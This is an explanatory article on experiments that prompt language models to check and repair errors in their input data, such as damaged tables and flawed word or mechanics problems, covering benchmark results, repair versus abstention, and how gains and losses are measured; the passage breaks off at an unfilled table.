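# Telling a language model to check and repair its input data before reasoning: when it helps and when it hurts

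## What does it mean to tell a model to check its data first, and how is the effect measured?

A checking instruction is text in a prompt that tells a language model to look for errors in its input, and usually to fix or flag them, before it answers. The input can be a spreadsheet, a word problem, a file of case notes, or a question that rests on a false assumption. Human analysts routinely do this kind of checking because a correct calculation on wrong numbers gives a wrong result, and it takes much of their time. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites an estimate that data scientists spend up to 80% of their time preparing data. Language models usually treat their input as correct without checking it. Most of the experiments that tell them to check date from 2025 and 2026, and the results depend a good deal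 on how the instruction is worded and exactly what is compared.

### How a wrong value gets into an answer

A language model reads its prompt as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), so a table pasted into the prompt is part of the same sequence as the question. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about damaged tables, pastes the whole table into the prompt as comma-separated values. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tests tables supplied as text, as a picture, and as a file in a code sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can write and run programs. A model given only the file has none of the table in its input until it writes and runs a program to open it.

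However a wrong value gets into the data, it looks much like a right one. Suppose a taxi company's software writes -1 when it fails to record a fare. Nothing marks the -1 as a placeholder, so a model asked for the average fare includes it in the sum and divides. A fare that reads "TEST" can crash a program, which can alert the user to the problem, but -1 is a valid number and the calculation runs normally. Dutta and colleagues conclude that current models are strongly biased toward assuming that tables are well formed.

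Word problems go wrong the same way. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a library with 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish. The problem later gives the German share as 20%. One reply ignores the contradiction and answers that there are 20 Spanish books. Another points it out, says it will use the later figure, and answers 15.

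Many data errors don't affect the answer. Misspelling a driver's name, for example, doesn't change the average fare. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a critical cell as one that is both wrong and able to affect the answer to the question. A useful check has to find those cells, so the model must understand the question before it can tell which errors matter.

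### One instruction, two outcomes

Gu and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a small taxi table in which one fare is -1.00. A simplified version has four rides, with fares of 18, 25, 28 and -1 dollars. The naive mean is 70 / 4 = 17.5. A fare can't be negative, and the real fare can't be worked out from this table, so it is sensible to leave that ride out. The mean of the other three is 71 / 3 = 23.67.

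Now suppose the fourth fare is 95 and is genuine, perhaps for a long trip to an airport. The correct mean is 166 / 4 = 41.5. A model told to check for bad data may treat the 95 as an outlier, drop it, and return 23.67. The instruction that corrected the first answer would then make this one wrong. Because the output is 23.67 in both cases, a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model was right to drop the fare.

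A distance column might show whether 95 dollars is an error, since that amount is plausible for forty miles but absurd for one. Without that column, the model is guessing, and an instruction to check the data makes it more likely to guess "error".

Checking the input differs from checking an answer, in which a model reviews reasoning it has already written. A model that rechecks the sum 18 + 25 + 28 - 1 = 70 will find it correct, but the mean will still be wrong because the error is in the input.

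### Five kinds of checking instruction

Researchers have worded the instruction in quite different ways, and the differences decide how much the model has to find out for itself.

A conditional instruction has the form "if the table looks inconsistent, correct it first". Dutta and colleagues tested a one-line instruction of this kind. Such an instruction doesn't tell the model that the table contains an error, so a model that finds nothing odd can go straight to the calculation.

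A required inspection step makes the model search for errors. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to act as "a diagnostic table inspector" and forbid it to repair the table or answer the question. It must return a list of suspect rows, which may be empty, and give the column concerned and a short reason that a reader could verify in the table for each row. They also tell it not to list a row merely because it is unusual or extreme, which helps protect cases like the 95-dollar fare. The model answers the question in a separate step.

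A warning goes further by telling the model that the input contains errors. The standing prompt in *RADAR* comes close. It names five kinds of problem (missing data, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formatting and inconsistent logic) and tells the model to address them carefully, whether or not the table has any. Zhang and colleagues quote one line of it: "If data is irrecoverable or suspect, discard the row." This is good advice for the fare of -1, but for the fare of 95 it comes close to telling the model to over-correct, that is, to change or drop sound data and so get a wrong answer where it would have been right.

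A model given a list of located errors doesn't have to find them and only has to decide what to do about them. Zhang and colleagues put a visible ERROR tag around each critical cell, left the wrong value inside it, and told the model that the tags were verified. In another of their set-ups, the list comes from the model's own earlier inspections, and the prompt describes each entry as a lead to verify, not as proof. This caution matters because a model that treats an unverified list as correct accepts all of its false alarms (reports of errors in parts of the input that are sound).

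The last kind is a forced label. The prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) require the model to choose exactly one of ANSWER, CLARIFY and ABSTAIN, and forbid it to answer the question at that stage. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, posed mechanics problems and required a status of "solved" or "cannot solve" with every solution. In one variant, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for a defect type and a reason. That prompt doesn't tell the model to check anything, but it still belongs here because asking for a defect type suggests that the problem may have a defect.

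Prompts often mix these kinds, which makes it impossible to tell which part caused the effect. For example, an early prompt by Yang and Wang told the models to check the problem and also offered them the "flawed" label. They later tested the instruction and the label separately, but at different times, so that comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of either one.

### Detection, repair and abstention

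Detection means noticing that a particular part of the input is wrong. Repair means replacing the wrong value with one that the evidence supports, or excluding it, before computing the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that detection is a classification task, in which the model sorts cells into sound and unsound, while repair requires it to generate something new.

In the taxi fare example, a model can detect that -1 is impossible and still get the wrong mean because it repairs the value incorrectly. It may replace -1 with 0, which gives a mean of 17.75, or treat the minus sign as a typing error and use 1, which gives 18.

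Zhang and colleagues' rule for repairs has three outcomes. EDIT applies only when the visible evidence determines one exact replacement, as when a missing body mass index can be calculated from the height and weight in the same row. DROP applies when answering the question requires the record, the record is plainly unusable, and no replacement has enough support. Everything else is NO-OP, meaning the model leaves the value alone. The fare of -1 falls under DROP and the genuine 95 under NO-OP, but such cases are hard to tell apart.

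Abstention means declining to answer because the input does not support an answer. Some inputs cannot be repaired. For example, a steel beam under a load that would make it collapse has no residual moment (the bending moment left after unloading), because it collapses before it can be unloaded. A model can detect such an error and still fail to abstain. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) prints a reply from the model Opus 5 about a beam loaded 30% past collapse. The reply states that the load exceeds the limit, but it still gives a residual moment and reports the problem as "solved".

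*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) studies problems that lack a necessary premise and sorts replies into five classes: the model invents the missing fact without saying so, states an assumption, abstains, gives a conditional answer, or asks for the missing information. The paper rates the last two above simply abstaining. That seems right for a conversation, but these replies may be less useful to a program that needs a number in a field.

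Studies differ on which of these behaviours counts as success. One of Yang and Wang's problems includes a gauge reading that contradicts the mechanics. The model Fable 5.1 named the inconsistency, set the reading aside, solved the rest and marked the problem "solved". A table benchmark would give credit for roughly this behaviour. Yang and Wang score it as a miss because they wanted the model to reject the problem as stated. Software that read only the status would miss the inconsistency, though an engineer who read the whole reply would see it.

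### The full experiment has four cells

To measure the effect of a checking instruction, an experimenter has to run both clean and damaged inputs with the unaware prompt (the task alone) and the aware prompt (the task plus the instruction), which makes four conditions.

| | Unaware prompt | Aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Can the model do the task at all? | Does the instruction spoil answers that would have been right? |
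| Damaged input | How much do errors cost when nothing points to them? | How many of those answers does the instruction recover? |

The gain from adding the instruction is the rise in accuracy on damaged inputs, and the loss is the fall in accuracy on clean inputs.

Yang and Wang's forced-label experiment measures all four cells. They wrote 30 mechanics problems in two versions, one sound and one made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Under the ordinary prompt, the model Opus 4.8 solved 24 of the 30 sound problems and rejected 9 of the 30 impossible ones. When offered the "flawed" label, it rejected all 30 impossible problems but solved only 19 of the sound ones. Testing only impossible problems would have shown a perfect score and missed the drop on sound ones. Yang and Wang also counted the pairs in which the model got both versions right, which rose from 8 to 19. For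 this model, on an even mix of sound and impossible problems, the label helped much more than it hurt.

Many studies leave out one of the conditions needed for comparison. Without results on clean inputs, a low score on damaged ones is hard to interpret. In the version of *RADAR* without code, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, correctly answered 1.9% of the questions about tables with bad values. It also scored 1.9% on clean tables, so it could hardly do the task even without bad values, and its low score on the damaged tables doesn't show that it overlooked the errors.

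*RADAR* itself has no unaware prompt, because Gu and colleagues told every model to watch for all five types of error. Using code, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 100% on clean tables and 41.1% on tables with logical contradictions. This drop measures the damage that remains after a warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped.

The condition most easily left out is the aware prompt on clean inputs. Li and colleagues built 1,200 problems in three versions: sound, flawed, and flawed with an instruction to check. They did not test the instruction on sound problems. Dutta and colleagues report a single clean accuracy for each model and set-up, but the full design needs one for each prompt. Experiments like these can detect a gain on flawed inputs but not a loss on clean ones. There is good reason to expect such a loss. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*,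 Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested questions with and without false presuppositions (things a question wrongly takes for granted). The methods best at catching false presuppositions tended to do worst on ordinary questions. How much the loss matters depends on how common damaged inputs are. The break-even rate is the share of damaged inputs above which an instruction gains more correct answers than it loses.

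The two prompts also need to run side by side, because a model's results can change between collections. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fresh collection that started about a day after the first, with the prompts unchanged. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers simply vary that much. If they had collected the unaware answers on one day and the aware answers on another, a swing of that size could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the wording.

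### Accuracy, percentage points and robustness

Most of the table studies score answers by exact match, which makes accuracy the share of questions on which the final answer equals the reference answer. Gu and colleagues allow decimals to differ by one unit in the last place, so 23.66 and 23.68 would both pass for the damaged taxi table. With no partial credit, a model that misses the bad fare and answers 17.5 scores zero, as does one that notices the fare but repairs it badly and answers 18. Exact match alone therefore cannot distinguish a missed error from a bad repair.

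Researchers have to measure detection directly. Zhang and colleagues count a success only when the model lists every row that contains a critical cell. Extra rows don't lower this score, so a model could get 100% by listing the whole table. For that reason, they also report the share of listed rows that contain a critical cell.

Changes in accuracy are measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 60% to 75% is 15 points, even though the number of correct answers grows by a quarter. Opus 4.8's rejection rate rose 70 points, from 30% to 100%, while its success rate on sound problems fell by about 17 points.

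Dutta and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on damaged inputs divided by accuracy on clean ones. A model that scores 80% on clean tables and 60% on damaged ones has a robustness of 75%. The ratio makes strong and weak models easier to compare, but it can be misleading because it can fall even when a model improves on both kinds of input. When Dutta and colleagues gave the small model Gemma-3-4B extra training on damaged and clean tables, its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9% on clean tables and from 30.4% to 39.1% on damaged ones, but its robustness fell from 93% to 70%.

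Dutta and colleagues divide the aware and the unaware scores by the same clean accuracy, so their robustness figures would not show any drop in accuracy that the instruction caused on clean tables.

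## How much does a one-line instruction help with damaged tables?

Adding one sentence to the prompt can remove about a quarter of a strong model's wrong answers on damaged tables. Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft found this in the most direct comparison of prompts with and without such an instruction. In the first version of their study, published in January 2026, they used 50 damaged tables and models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a later version, they used 506 damaged tables and newer models, which they ran in May. In both versions, the sentence usually helped strong models and did little for weak ones. It also worked much better on some kinds of damage than on others.

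### Tables that a person could repair

The 506 damaged tables come from 316 originals in WikiTQ, a public collection of questions about Wikipedia tables. Dutta and colleagues damaged the originals in nine ways and kept the results that passed filtering and human review. Four kinds of damage are semantic, meaning that a label or unit no longer fits the values in its column. The other five are structural, meaning that the values and labels are right but some are in the wrong place.

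A medal table from the January version has semantic damage, because its "Total" and "Gold" headings are swapped. The question is which country won the most medals. The Netherlands has 20 under "Total", 8 under "Silver", 0 under "Bronze" and 28 under "Gold". Italy has 11, 15, 3 and 29 in the same columns. The column headed "Gold" must hold the totals, since no country can win more golds than medals and 20 + 8 + 0 = 28. The right answer is therefore Italy, but a model that uses the headings as written will answer the Netherlands.

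In one example of structural damage, two rows of a 20-row timesheet have slid one cell to the right, so the overtime column holds those employees' ordinary hours, 7.5 and 8. The question is how many employees did overtime. With the unaware prompt, GPT-5 wrote a program that counted everyone with a positive number in the overtime column. It ran without an error and returned 10. With the aware prompt, GPT-5 wrote a program that looked for rows with an empty first cell and an entry number in the date column, moved them back into line, and then counted. It returned the correct answer, 8.

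These tests make it easy for a checking instruction to help. The damage never destroys a value, so a full repair always exists and the model never has to drop a record or abstain. This excludes cases such as a taxi fare recorded as -1, where the true fare is lost. The January tables were also small, with 19 rows on average and one kind of damage each. Dutta and colleagues point out that real tables are larger and often have several errors that interact. The results are probably better evidence of whether a model will make an easy repair when told to than of how well it would handle a neglected company spreadsheet.

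Because the tables are public, a model might also have seen the answers in its training data. The damage leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model that remembered it would look as if it had repaired the table. Dutta and colleagues searched the logs of the models that ran code and found no program with a remembered answer written into it. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model that worked without code, they had another language model inspect 278 correct solutions. It found an explicit repair in all but 17, and the researchers read those 17 and found an unstated repair in each. So a correct answer on a damaged table is fairly good evidence that the model repaired the table.

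### The sentence itself

The unaware prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst, study the table's structure and content, and then give a direct answer. Models with a code sandbox are also told to write and run Python, and to retry up to five times if a program fails. The aware prompt adds one instruction: if the table has structural or semantic inconsistencies, the model should "correct these issues prior to analysis". The two sandbox prompts also differ in a few other words, but these differences seem unlikely to matter.

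The added sentence gives shifted rows, shifted columns and semantic misalignment as examples of what might be wrong, and these are the kinds of damage in the test. A user who didn't know what was wrong with a file would have to write a vaguer instruction, which might help less. However, the unaware prompt already tells the model to study the table's structure, so it is not a careless baseline.

### Gains by model

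The table below gives accuracy on damaged tables. The models received the damaged tables as text and had a code sandbox, except for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had only the text.

| Model | Damaged tables | Unaware prompt | Aware prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 506 | 78.9% | 84.5% | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 506 | 65.0% | 74.1% | +9.1 |
| TableLLM | 506 | 7.8% | 7.3% | -0.5 |
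| GPT-5 | 50 | 74% | 86% | +12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 | 48% | 62% | +14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 78% | 80% | +2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 50 | 60% | 54% | -6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| TableGPT2 | 50 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| TableLLM | 50 | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 10% | 4% | -6 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.4 got about 46 more tables right and Claude Opus 4.6 about 28 more, in each case roughly 26% of the tables the model had been getting wrong. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. If the two runs were independent samples of 506 tables, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.4 for Opus, so the gains would be 3.2 and 2.3 standard errors. Using the same tables for both prompts should make the comparison more precise, although some of the damaged tables share an original and so are not fully independent.

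The choice of model still mattered more than the sentence did. Opus without the instruction beat GPT-5.4 with it.

The January figures are much less precise. Each table is worth two points, so GPT-5.2's gain amounts to one table. That version also counts a question as correct if any of three attempts is right. This can hide a real benefit, because a model that repairs a table in one of three attempts without the instruction, and in all three with it, gets the same score both times. It also makes every score higher than a user who asks once should expect.

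The instruction raised accuracy in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and set-up in January, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in three. Dutta and colleagues describe "consistent improvements" in the caption to the results, which slightly overstates them. Their statement in the abstract that models correct some distortions, "though not consistently or completely", is more accurate.

The weakest models had little to gain from any prompt. TableLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specially for tables, answered only 32% of the January questions correctly even on clean tables. With the instruction, it got one more damaged table right in January and two or three fewer in the larger test, so the instruction had no visible effect. The scores of Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-R1-Distill also barely changed in the larger test.

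DeepSeek-R1-Distill's results are harder to explain. Without being told to check, it kept 81% of its accuracy on clean tables when the tables were damaged, more than GPT-5 kept in any set-up, so it seems to have been repairing tables already. Dutta and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Mistral are strongly biased toward carrying out operations on a table without questioning it, so an instruction to check conflicts with their training and leads to hesitation or ineffective checks. That may well be true of Mistral, but it seems less likely for DeepSeek.

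DeepSeek's correct answers support the same conclusion. The researchers sorted them by whether the model dealt with the damage before computing or only after something had gone wrong. It dealt with the damage first in 17 of 30 correct answers with the unaware prompt and in 19 of 27 with the aware one. The instruction may have made DeepSeek check earlier, but it didn't produce more correct answers. Because the analysis leaves out the tables the model got wrong, it can't show how often DeepSeek noticed damage and then mishandled it.

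### Why the sandbox changes the gain

The instruction seems to help more when the model can run code. In January, Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on tables given as text and as pictures, with and without a code sandbox. Across the six combinations of model and table format, the average gain from the instruction was 8.7 points with the sandbox and 3.3 without it.

GPT-5's results on shifted rows suggest that much of its gain from the instruction came from repairing a weakness that the sandbox had introduced. Twelve of the January tables had rows that had shifted sideways. Given a picture of the table and the unaware prompt, GPT-5 got 11 of the 12 right without a sandbox but only four with one. Adding the instruction brought the sandbox score back up to 11 and left the other score unchanged. A program that refers to columns by name can run without the model ever examining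 the cells, as happened with the overtime question. The instruction prompts the model to examine them before it writes the program.

The evidence that the instruction helps more with a sandbox is weaker than the averages suggest. Without a sandbox, GPT-5.1 got fewer than half of the clean tables right, so there was little lost accuracy for the instruction to recover. Excluding GPT-5.1, the average gain is 8.5 points with the sandbox and 6.5 without it. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern on pictures, gaining 12 points without the sandbox and 4 with it.

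Supplying only a file is the most realistic set-up for a data agent (a model that does tasks by running code), since real files are often too large to paste into a prompt. With this set-up in January, the instruction raised GPT-5's score from 68% to 82%, GPT-5.1's from 46% to 52%, and GPT-5.2's from 76% to 78%.

### Swapped labels, shifted rows and shifted columns

Nearly all of the January gain came from structural damage. Across the 15 set-ups that used a GPT model, total correct answers rose from 207 to 249 out of 420 on structurally damaged tables, and from 266 to 271 out of 330 on semantically damaged ones. This is partly because semantic damage left less room for improvement. Without any instruction, the models already got 81% of those tables right, against 49% for structural damage. But the instruction also reduced wrong answers by a larger share on structural damage, about 20% compared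 with 8% on semantic damage.

The instruction could also hurt accuracy within one of these groups while helping overall. With text and a sandbox, GPT-5.1 went from 5 to 15 correct answers on the 28 structurally damaged tables, but from 19 to 16 on the 22 semantically damaged ones. The drop of three could be due to chance, but a single accuracy figure for all damaged tables doesn't show it. Nor does it show whether a model answered some tables correctly without the instruction and wrongly with it.

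Among types of structural damage, the instruction helped much more with shifted rows than with shifted columns. In the nine January set-ups with a GPT model and a sandbox, it raised correct answers on tables with rows shifted sideways from 56% to 81% (61 to 88 out of 108). On tables with a column shifted up or down, correct answers rose only from 22% to 28% (22 to 28 out of 99). The best result by any model on shifted columns was five out of 11, by GPT-5 with the instruction.

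A table of cities shows why shifted columns are so hard. It gives populations from the 2000 and 2010 censuses, but the whole 2010 column, including its heading, has moved up one row. The task is to name the three cities that grew most. Reading straight across gives Antigo, Beaver Dam and Bayfield, with Antigo growing from 8,560 people to 72,623. But 72,623 is the 2010 population of Appleton, one row down, which had 70,087 people in 2000. The correct answer is Appleton, Baraboo and Beloit.

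A row shifted sideways puts a job title in the project column and a date in the employee column, so even a rough check of data types will catch it. A population column shifted upwards is harder to catch because its numbers are still believable populations. The signs of the error are that Wisconsin towns appear to grow eightfold in ten years, one number sits among the headings, and the last city has no number. Dutta and colleagues blame training that encourages models to infer a table's meaning from its headings and first few rows. That would explain why a model misses a blank cell at the bottom, but this table also has a stray number at the top.

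They also noticed that models that do see something wrong tend to treat it as ordinary data cleaning. The models remove or ignore the misaligned columns and empty cells instead of moving the column back. In the city table, such a model might delete the stray number at the top and the incomplete row at the bottom. The table would then look tidy, but every remaining city would still have its neighbour's population.

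In the larger test, the instruction lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on vertically shifted tables in some set-ups. Dutta and colleagues suggest over-correction as the cause. The cleaning habit makes that plausible, since a model told to fix a table has more reason to delete data. But the evidence is weak, because the category has only about 61 tables and a fall from 26.2% to 23.0% means 14 correct answers instead of 16. None of the GPT set-ups in January showed a fall on shifted columns. It is safer to conclude that the instruction does very little for this kind of damage, and that whether it does harm is still unknown.

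### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest gap in the evidence is how the instruction affects accuracy on clean tables. Each model and set-up has only one clean accuracy, which apparently comes from the unaware prompt. Even a small loss would matter, because most tables in many settings are undamaged. If one table in ten is damaged, losing one point on the clean tables would cancel GPT-5.4's nine-point gain on the damaged ones.

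The conditional wording gives some reason for hope, as do the perfect scores of several GPT models on the clean tables in January, but neither shows how the aware prompt affects results on clean tables. Running that prompt on the 316 originals would answer the question for these tables, and would cost less than the experiment Dutta and colleagues have already run.

The study also doesn't compare the instruction with a neutral sentence, such as a reminder to work carefully, so part of the gain might come from any extra request for care. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) shows why such controls are useful. It compared instructions to verify the work with a plain second attempt, using data agents whose tables were sound but whose tools returned wrong results. When only the first tool result was wrong, the second attempt was competitive with the instructions. A retry would probably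 help less with a damaged table, because the second attempt would read the same bad data, so a neutral sentence would be the better control here.

To tell whether the model missed the damage or repaired it badly, experimenters would have to show it the errors or give it the repaired table, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Training a model to check by habit

Dutta and colleagues also tried to train models to check tables without being told to. They trained two small open models, from the Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families, to work through a table in five steps: scan it for inconsistencies, flag them, repair them, compute the answer, and state a conclusion. The training ran on a modest graphics card, an NVIDIA Tesla T4 with 16 GB of memory, so a small team could use the method.

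Because data was limited, the researchers split it into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. On damaged tables, Gemma-3-4B gained about as much from this training as GPT-5.4 did from a one-sentence instruction, and it gained far more on clean ones. The results varied widely between the parts, so the averages are only a rough guide to what another team would get.

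The larger gain on clean tables suggests that much of what Gemma learned was how to answer questions about tables in general. The researchers compared the trained models only with the untrained originals, which doesn't show how much the scanning and repairing steps contributed. A better comparison would be with a second copy trained on the same questions without those steps. Unlike the prompting results, though, these results include accuracy on clean tables after training.

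### Newer models and other table tests

The gains are too uneven to establish whether the instruction helps less as models improve. In the January results, averaged over five set-ups, GPT-5 gained 10.8 points, GPT-5.1 gained 3.6 and GPT-5.2 gained 4.4. GPT-5.4 later gained 9.1, but on the larger and different set of tables. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are now well behind the strongest models.

Newer models can find faults when asked about them. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted problems in public tables of 1,000 rows and asked six models about them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For one problem, the model had to name a made-up label that stood for missing values. For another, it had to find an added column that marked the rows with corrupted values. Using Python, the models answered 83.8% of these data-quality questions correctly, and the weakest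 model answered 77.6% correctly.

A question about a particular fault is a much stronger prompt than a general sentence about inconsistencies, because it reveals that a fault exists and roughly what kind it is. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the models would notice the same faults unasked while doing an ordinary calculation on the tables. Their result shows that the models can detect such faults, but not how much of that ability a one-line instruction would bring out.

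Business workbooks are a harder test because the formulas can be wrong as well as the values. The tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) include debugging workbooks with problems such as double counting, mismatched units and wrong cell references. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, had an overall accuracy of 34.89% across debugging and the other kinds of task. That figure doesn't measure the effect of an instruction, but it is a reason not to treat 84.5% on small Wikipedia tables as a general score for repairing data.

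*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a second test of aware prompts on tables. It made questions about spreadsheets and data files unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary column or adding a record that contradicted another. The right response was to decline or ask for clarification. A full refusal with the correct reason scored one point, and a reply that mentioned the problem but answered anyway scored half a point.

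Without a special prompt, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight models, with an average of only 24.21%. The models did best when something was plainly missing, with a combined score of 16.49%, and almost never objected to contradictions, where they scored 0.46%. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked for the total number of range hoods a company had launched. Two rows with the same product and barcodes listed different quantities, 43 and 25, so the total was either 1,151 or 1,133. The model added both rows and answered 1,176.

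Shi and colleagues report that prompts which mention the possible damage "can significantly improve" these scores, especially for stronger models, but that reliability stays low in absolute terms. They give no figures for the improvement in their discussion, so it can't be compared with GPT-5.4's nine points. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that the models that gain most from an instruction to check are usually those already good at the task. Contradictory records are also harder to handle than shifted rows, because the table may not show which value is right, and then even a model that notices the two quantities has to stop and ask.

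## Why do answers stay wrong after the model has been told to look for errors?

A model told to look for errors can still miss them, or find them and handle them badly. In the tests by Dutta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had this instruction and still got about 15% of the damaged tables wrong, although all of them could be fully repaired. Across two studies that use the *RADAR* benchmark, models that could run code missed some errors but seemed to lose more answers by repairing errors wrongly. Models that couldn't run code often failed at the arithmetic too.

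### A benchmark that warns every model

Gu and colleagues built *RADAR* from 53 questions about real tables, such as the average fare per mile of New York taxi trips. Twelve data scientists chose public tables, cleaned them and wrote the questions. A team of experts then wrote programs that damage the tables in up to five ways: missing data, bad values (placeholders such as -1 or 9999), outliers, inconsistent formatting, and inconsistent logic, such as a trip that ends before it starts. Each program changes at most 10% of the rows, in places that make the ordinary calculation give a wrong answer or none at all.

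The program also produces a recovered table with the right repairs. The correct answer is the result of the ordinary calculation on that table. The model gets only the question and the damaged table, so it has to make the repairs itself, or make others that happen to give the same result. This scoring is objective, but it works only if each table has one right repair, and Gu and colleagues left out cases where analysts could reasonably disagree.

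They tested each model with and without a code sandbox. Both times, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question) described all five kinds of error and warned the model about them. Outliers, for instance, are "implausible extreme values that distort analysis", such as a breathing rate of 220 per minute. The model should "attempt to safely recover or correct flawed data when reasonable", and otherwise discard the row. These instructions are far more detailed than the single sentence that Dutta and colleagues used, but the model still has to work out whether a particular table is damaged, and where.

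The table below gives accuracy in percent for five of the nine set-ups that Gu and colleagues tested with code.

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
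| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

The results for o4-mini are the clearest, because its perfect score on the clean tables shows that it could understand the questions and do the calculations. Its score fell 59 points on the tables with inconsistent logic. Each column covers only about 50 tables, so one table is worth about two points, but the drop is far too large to be due to the small sample.

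Most of the models handled inconsistent formatting best. In a cell that reads "549444574.0 dollars", the correct number is still there, and the program only has to strip off the text. Inconsistent logic is harder because each value can look normal by itself. A runner's rank of 3 is wrong only if the finishing times show that someone else came third, and the model has to compare rows to detect the error.

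These models are all from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompt in August and September 2026 on five newer models, none of which were among that year's strongest. The best of the five when using code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, correctly answered 59.7% of 313 questions, which included questions about clean tables. o4-mini's results work out to about 68% on a similar mix of questions.

### What *RADAR* can't show about the instruction

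Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that it matters whether models can handle bad data "without explicit instruction", but *RADAR* can't show whether they can, because every prompt warns the models about errors. Its appendices break the results down by table size, kind of error and individual question, but every comparison keeps the list of errors in the prompt.

The results therefore show that a detailed instruction isn't enough, but not that it is useless. Without it, o4-mini might have scored 40% on tables with inconsistent logic, or only 10%. If the score would have been 10%, the instruction helped a lot, even though most of the answers were still wrong.

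### Dropping a row is easier than working out a value

To repair the damaged tables, the model must replace a value in some and drop a row in others. Suppose a health survey lists three men's body mass indexes as 22, 31 and blank. The third man weighs 81 kilograms and is 1.80 metres tall, so his index is 81 / 1.80² = 25, and the mean is 26. A model that notices the blank but drops the row will answer 26.5 and score zero.

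Gu and colleagues compared the two kinds of repair in four of the stronger models, leaving out formatting errors. With code, o4-mini was right on 67.6% of the tables that needed rows dropped and 44.8% of those that needed a value worked out or replaced. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 66.7% and 31.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini showed the same pattern with much smaller gaps.

This pattern does not appear without code. DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.5% on dropping rows and 22.9% on working out values without the sandbox, which raised its score by 40 points on dropping rows but by less than nine on working out values. For o4-mini, the sandbox raised the score on dropping rows by about 19 points and lowered the score on working out values by three. A model can drop every row with a blank using one short command, without looking closely at the table. To fill in a missing index, it has to notice that two other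 columns determine the value.

The prompt's advice to discard "suspect" rows may make this worse, since a suspect value can sometimes be recovered. But the comparison is imperfect evidence of a repair problem, because the two groups contain different questions and the errors that call for a new value may also be harder to notice.

One of the printed transcripts shows how a list of possible errors can lead a model to plan stock fixes before checking the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the average speed of a moving object from its recorded positions. It went through the prompt's five headings and planned a standard step for nearly all of them: turn anything that isn't a number into a blank, drop rows with blanks, remove repeated timestamps, and remove speeds far from the middle half of the values. It planned no separate step for placeholders such as 9999, since the speed filter was supposed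 to catch them. It wrote all of this into a single program before running any checks on the data. The table was clean, and the speed filter removed genuine speeds, which made the answer wrong.

In another transcript, o4-mini handled the data properly and still got the answer wrong, so no improvement in input checking would have prevented the mistake. The question was about the average number of nurses employed in certain American states, and the table had missing data. The model's program returned 52,786, the correct answer. The model then redid the calculation in its own reasoning, got 51,738, and submitted that.

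### Models miss errors near the top of a table

Zhang and colleagues measured detection separately to distinguish missed errors from bad repairs. They call a cell critical if it is wrong and can affect the answer, and a row critical if it contains such a cell. The complete discovery rate is the percentage of trials in which the model lists every critical row, so finding seven out of eight counts as a failure. This is strict but sensible for questions with an exact answer, since one overlooked fare of -1 is often enough to change an average.

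The experiment on position used 60 damaged tables from *RADAR*, 12 for each kind of error. It gathered the critical rows of each table into one block and moved the block from the top to the bottom in five steps, keeping the other rows in the same order. The questions don't depend on row order, so the correct answer and the errors stayed the same. The model only had to list the suspect rows. A second experiment, with 59 of the tables, kept the average position of the critical rows fixed and changed the distance between them. In a table of 100 rows, the closest layout put them next to each other and the widest put them about 13 rows apart.

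The table gives complete discovery rates, in percent, for models without code.

| Model | Errors at the top | Errors at the bottom | Errors close together | Errors far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
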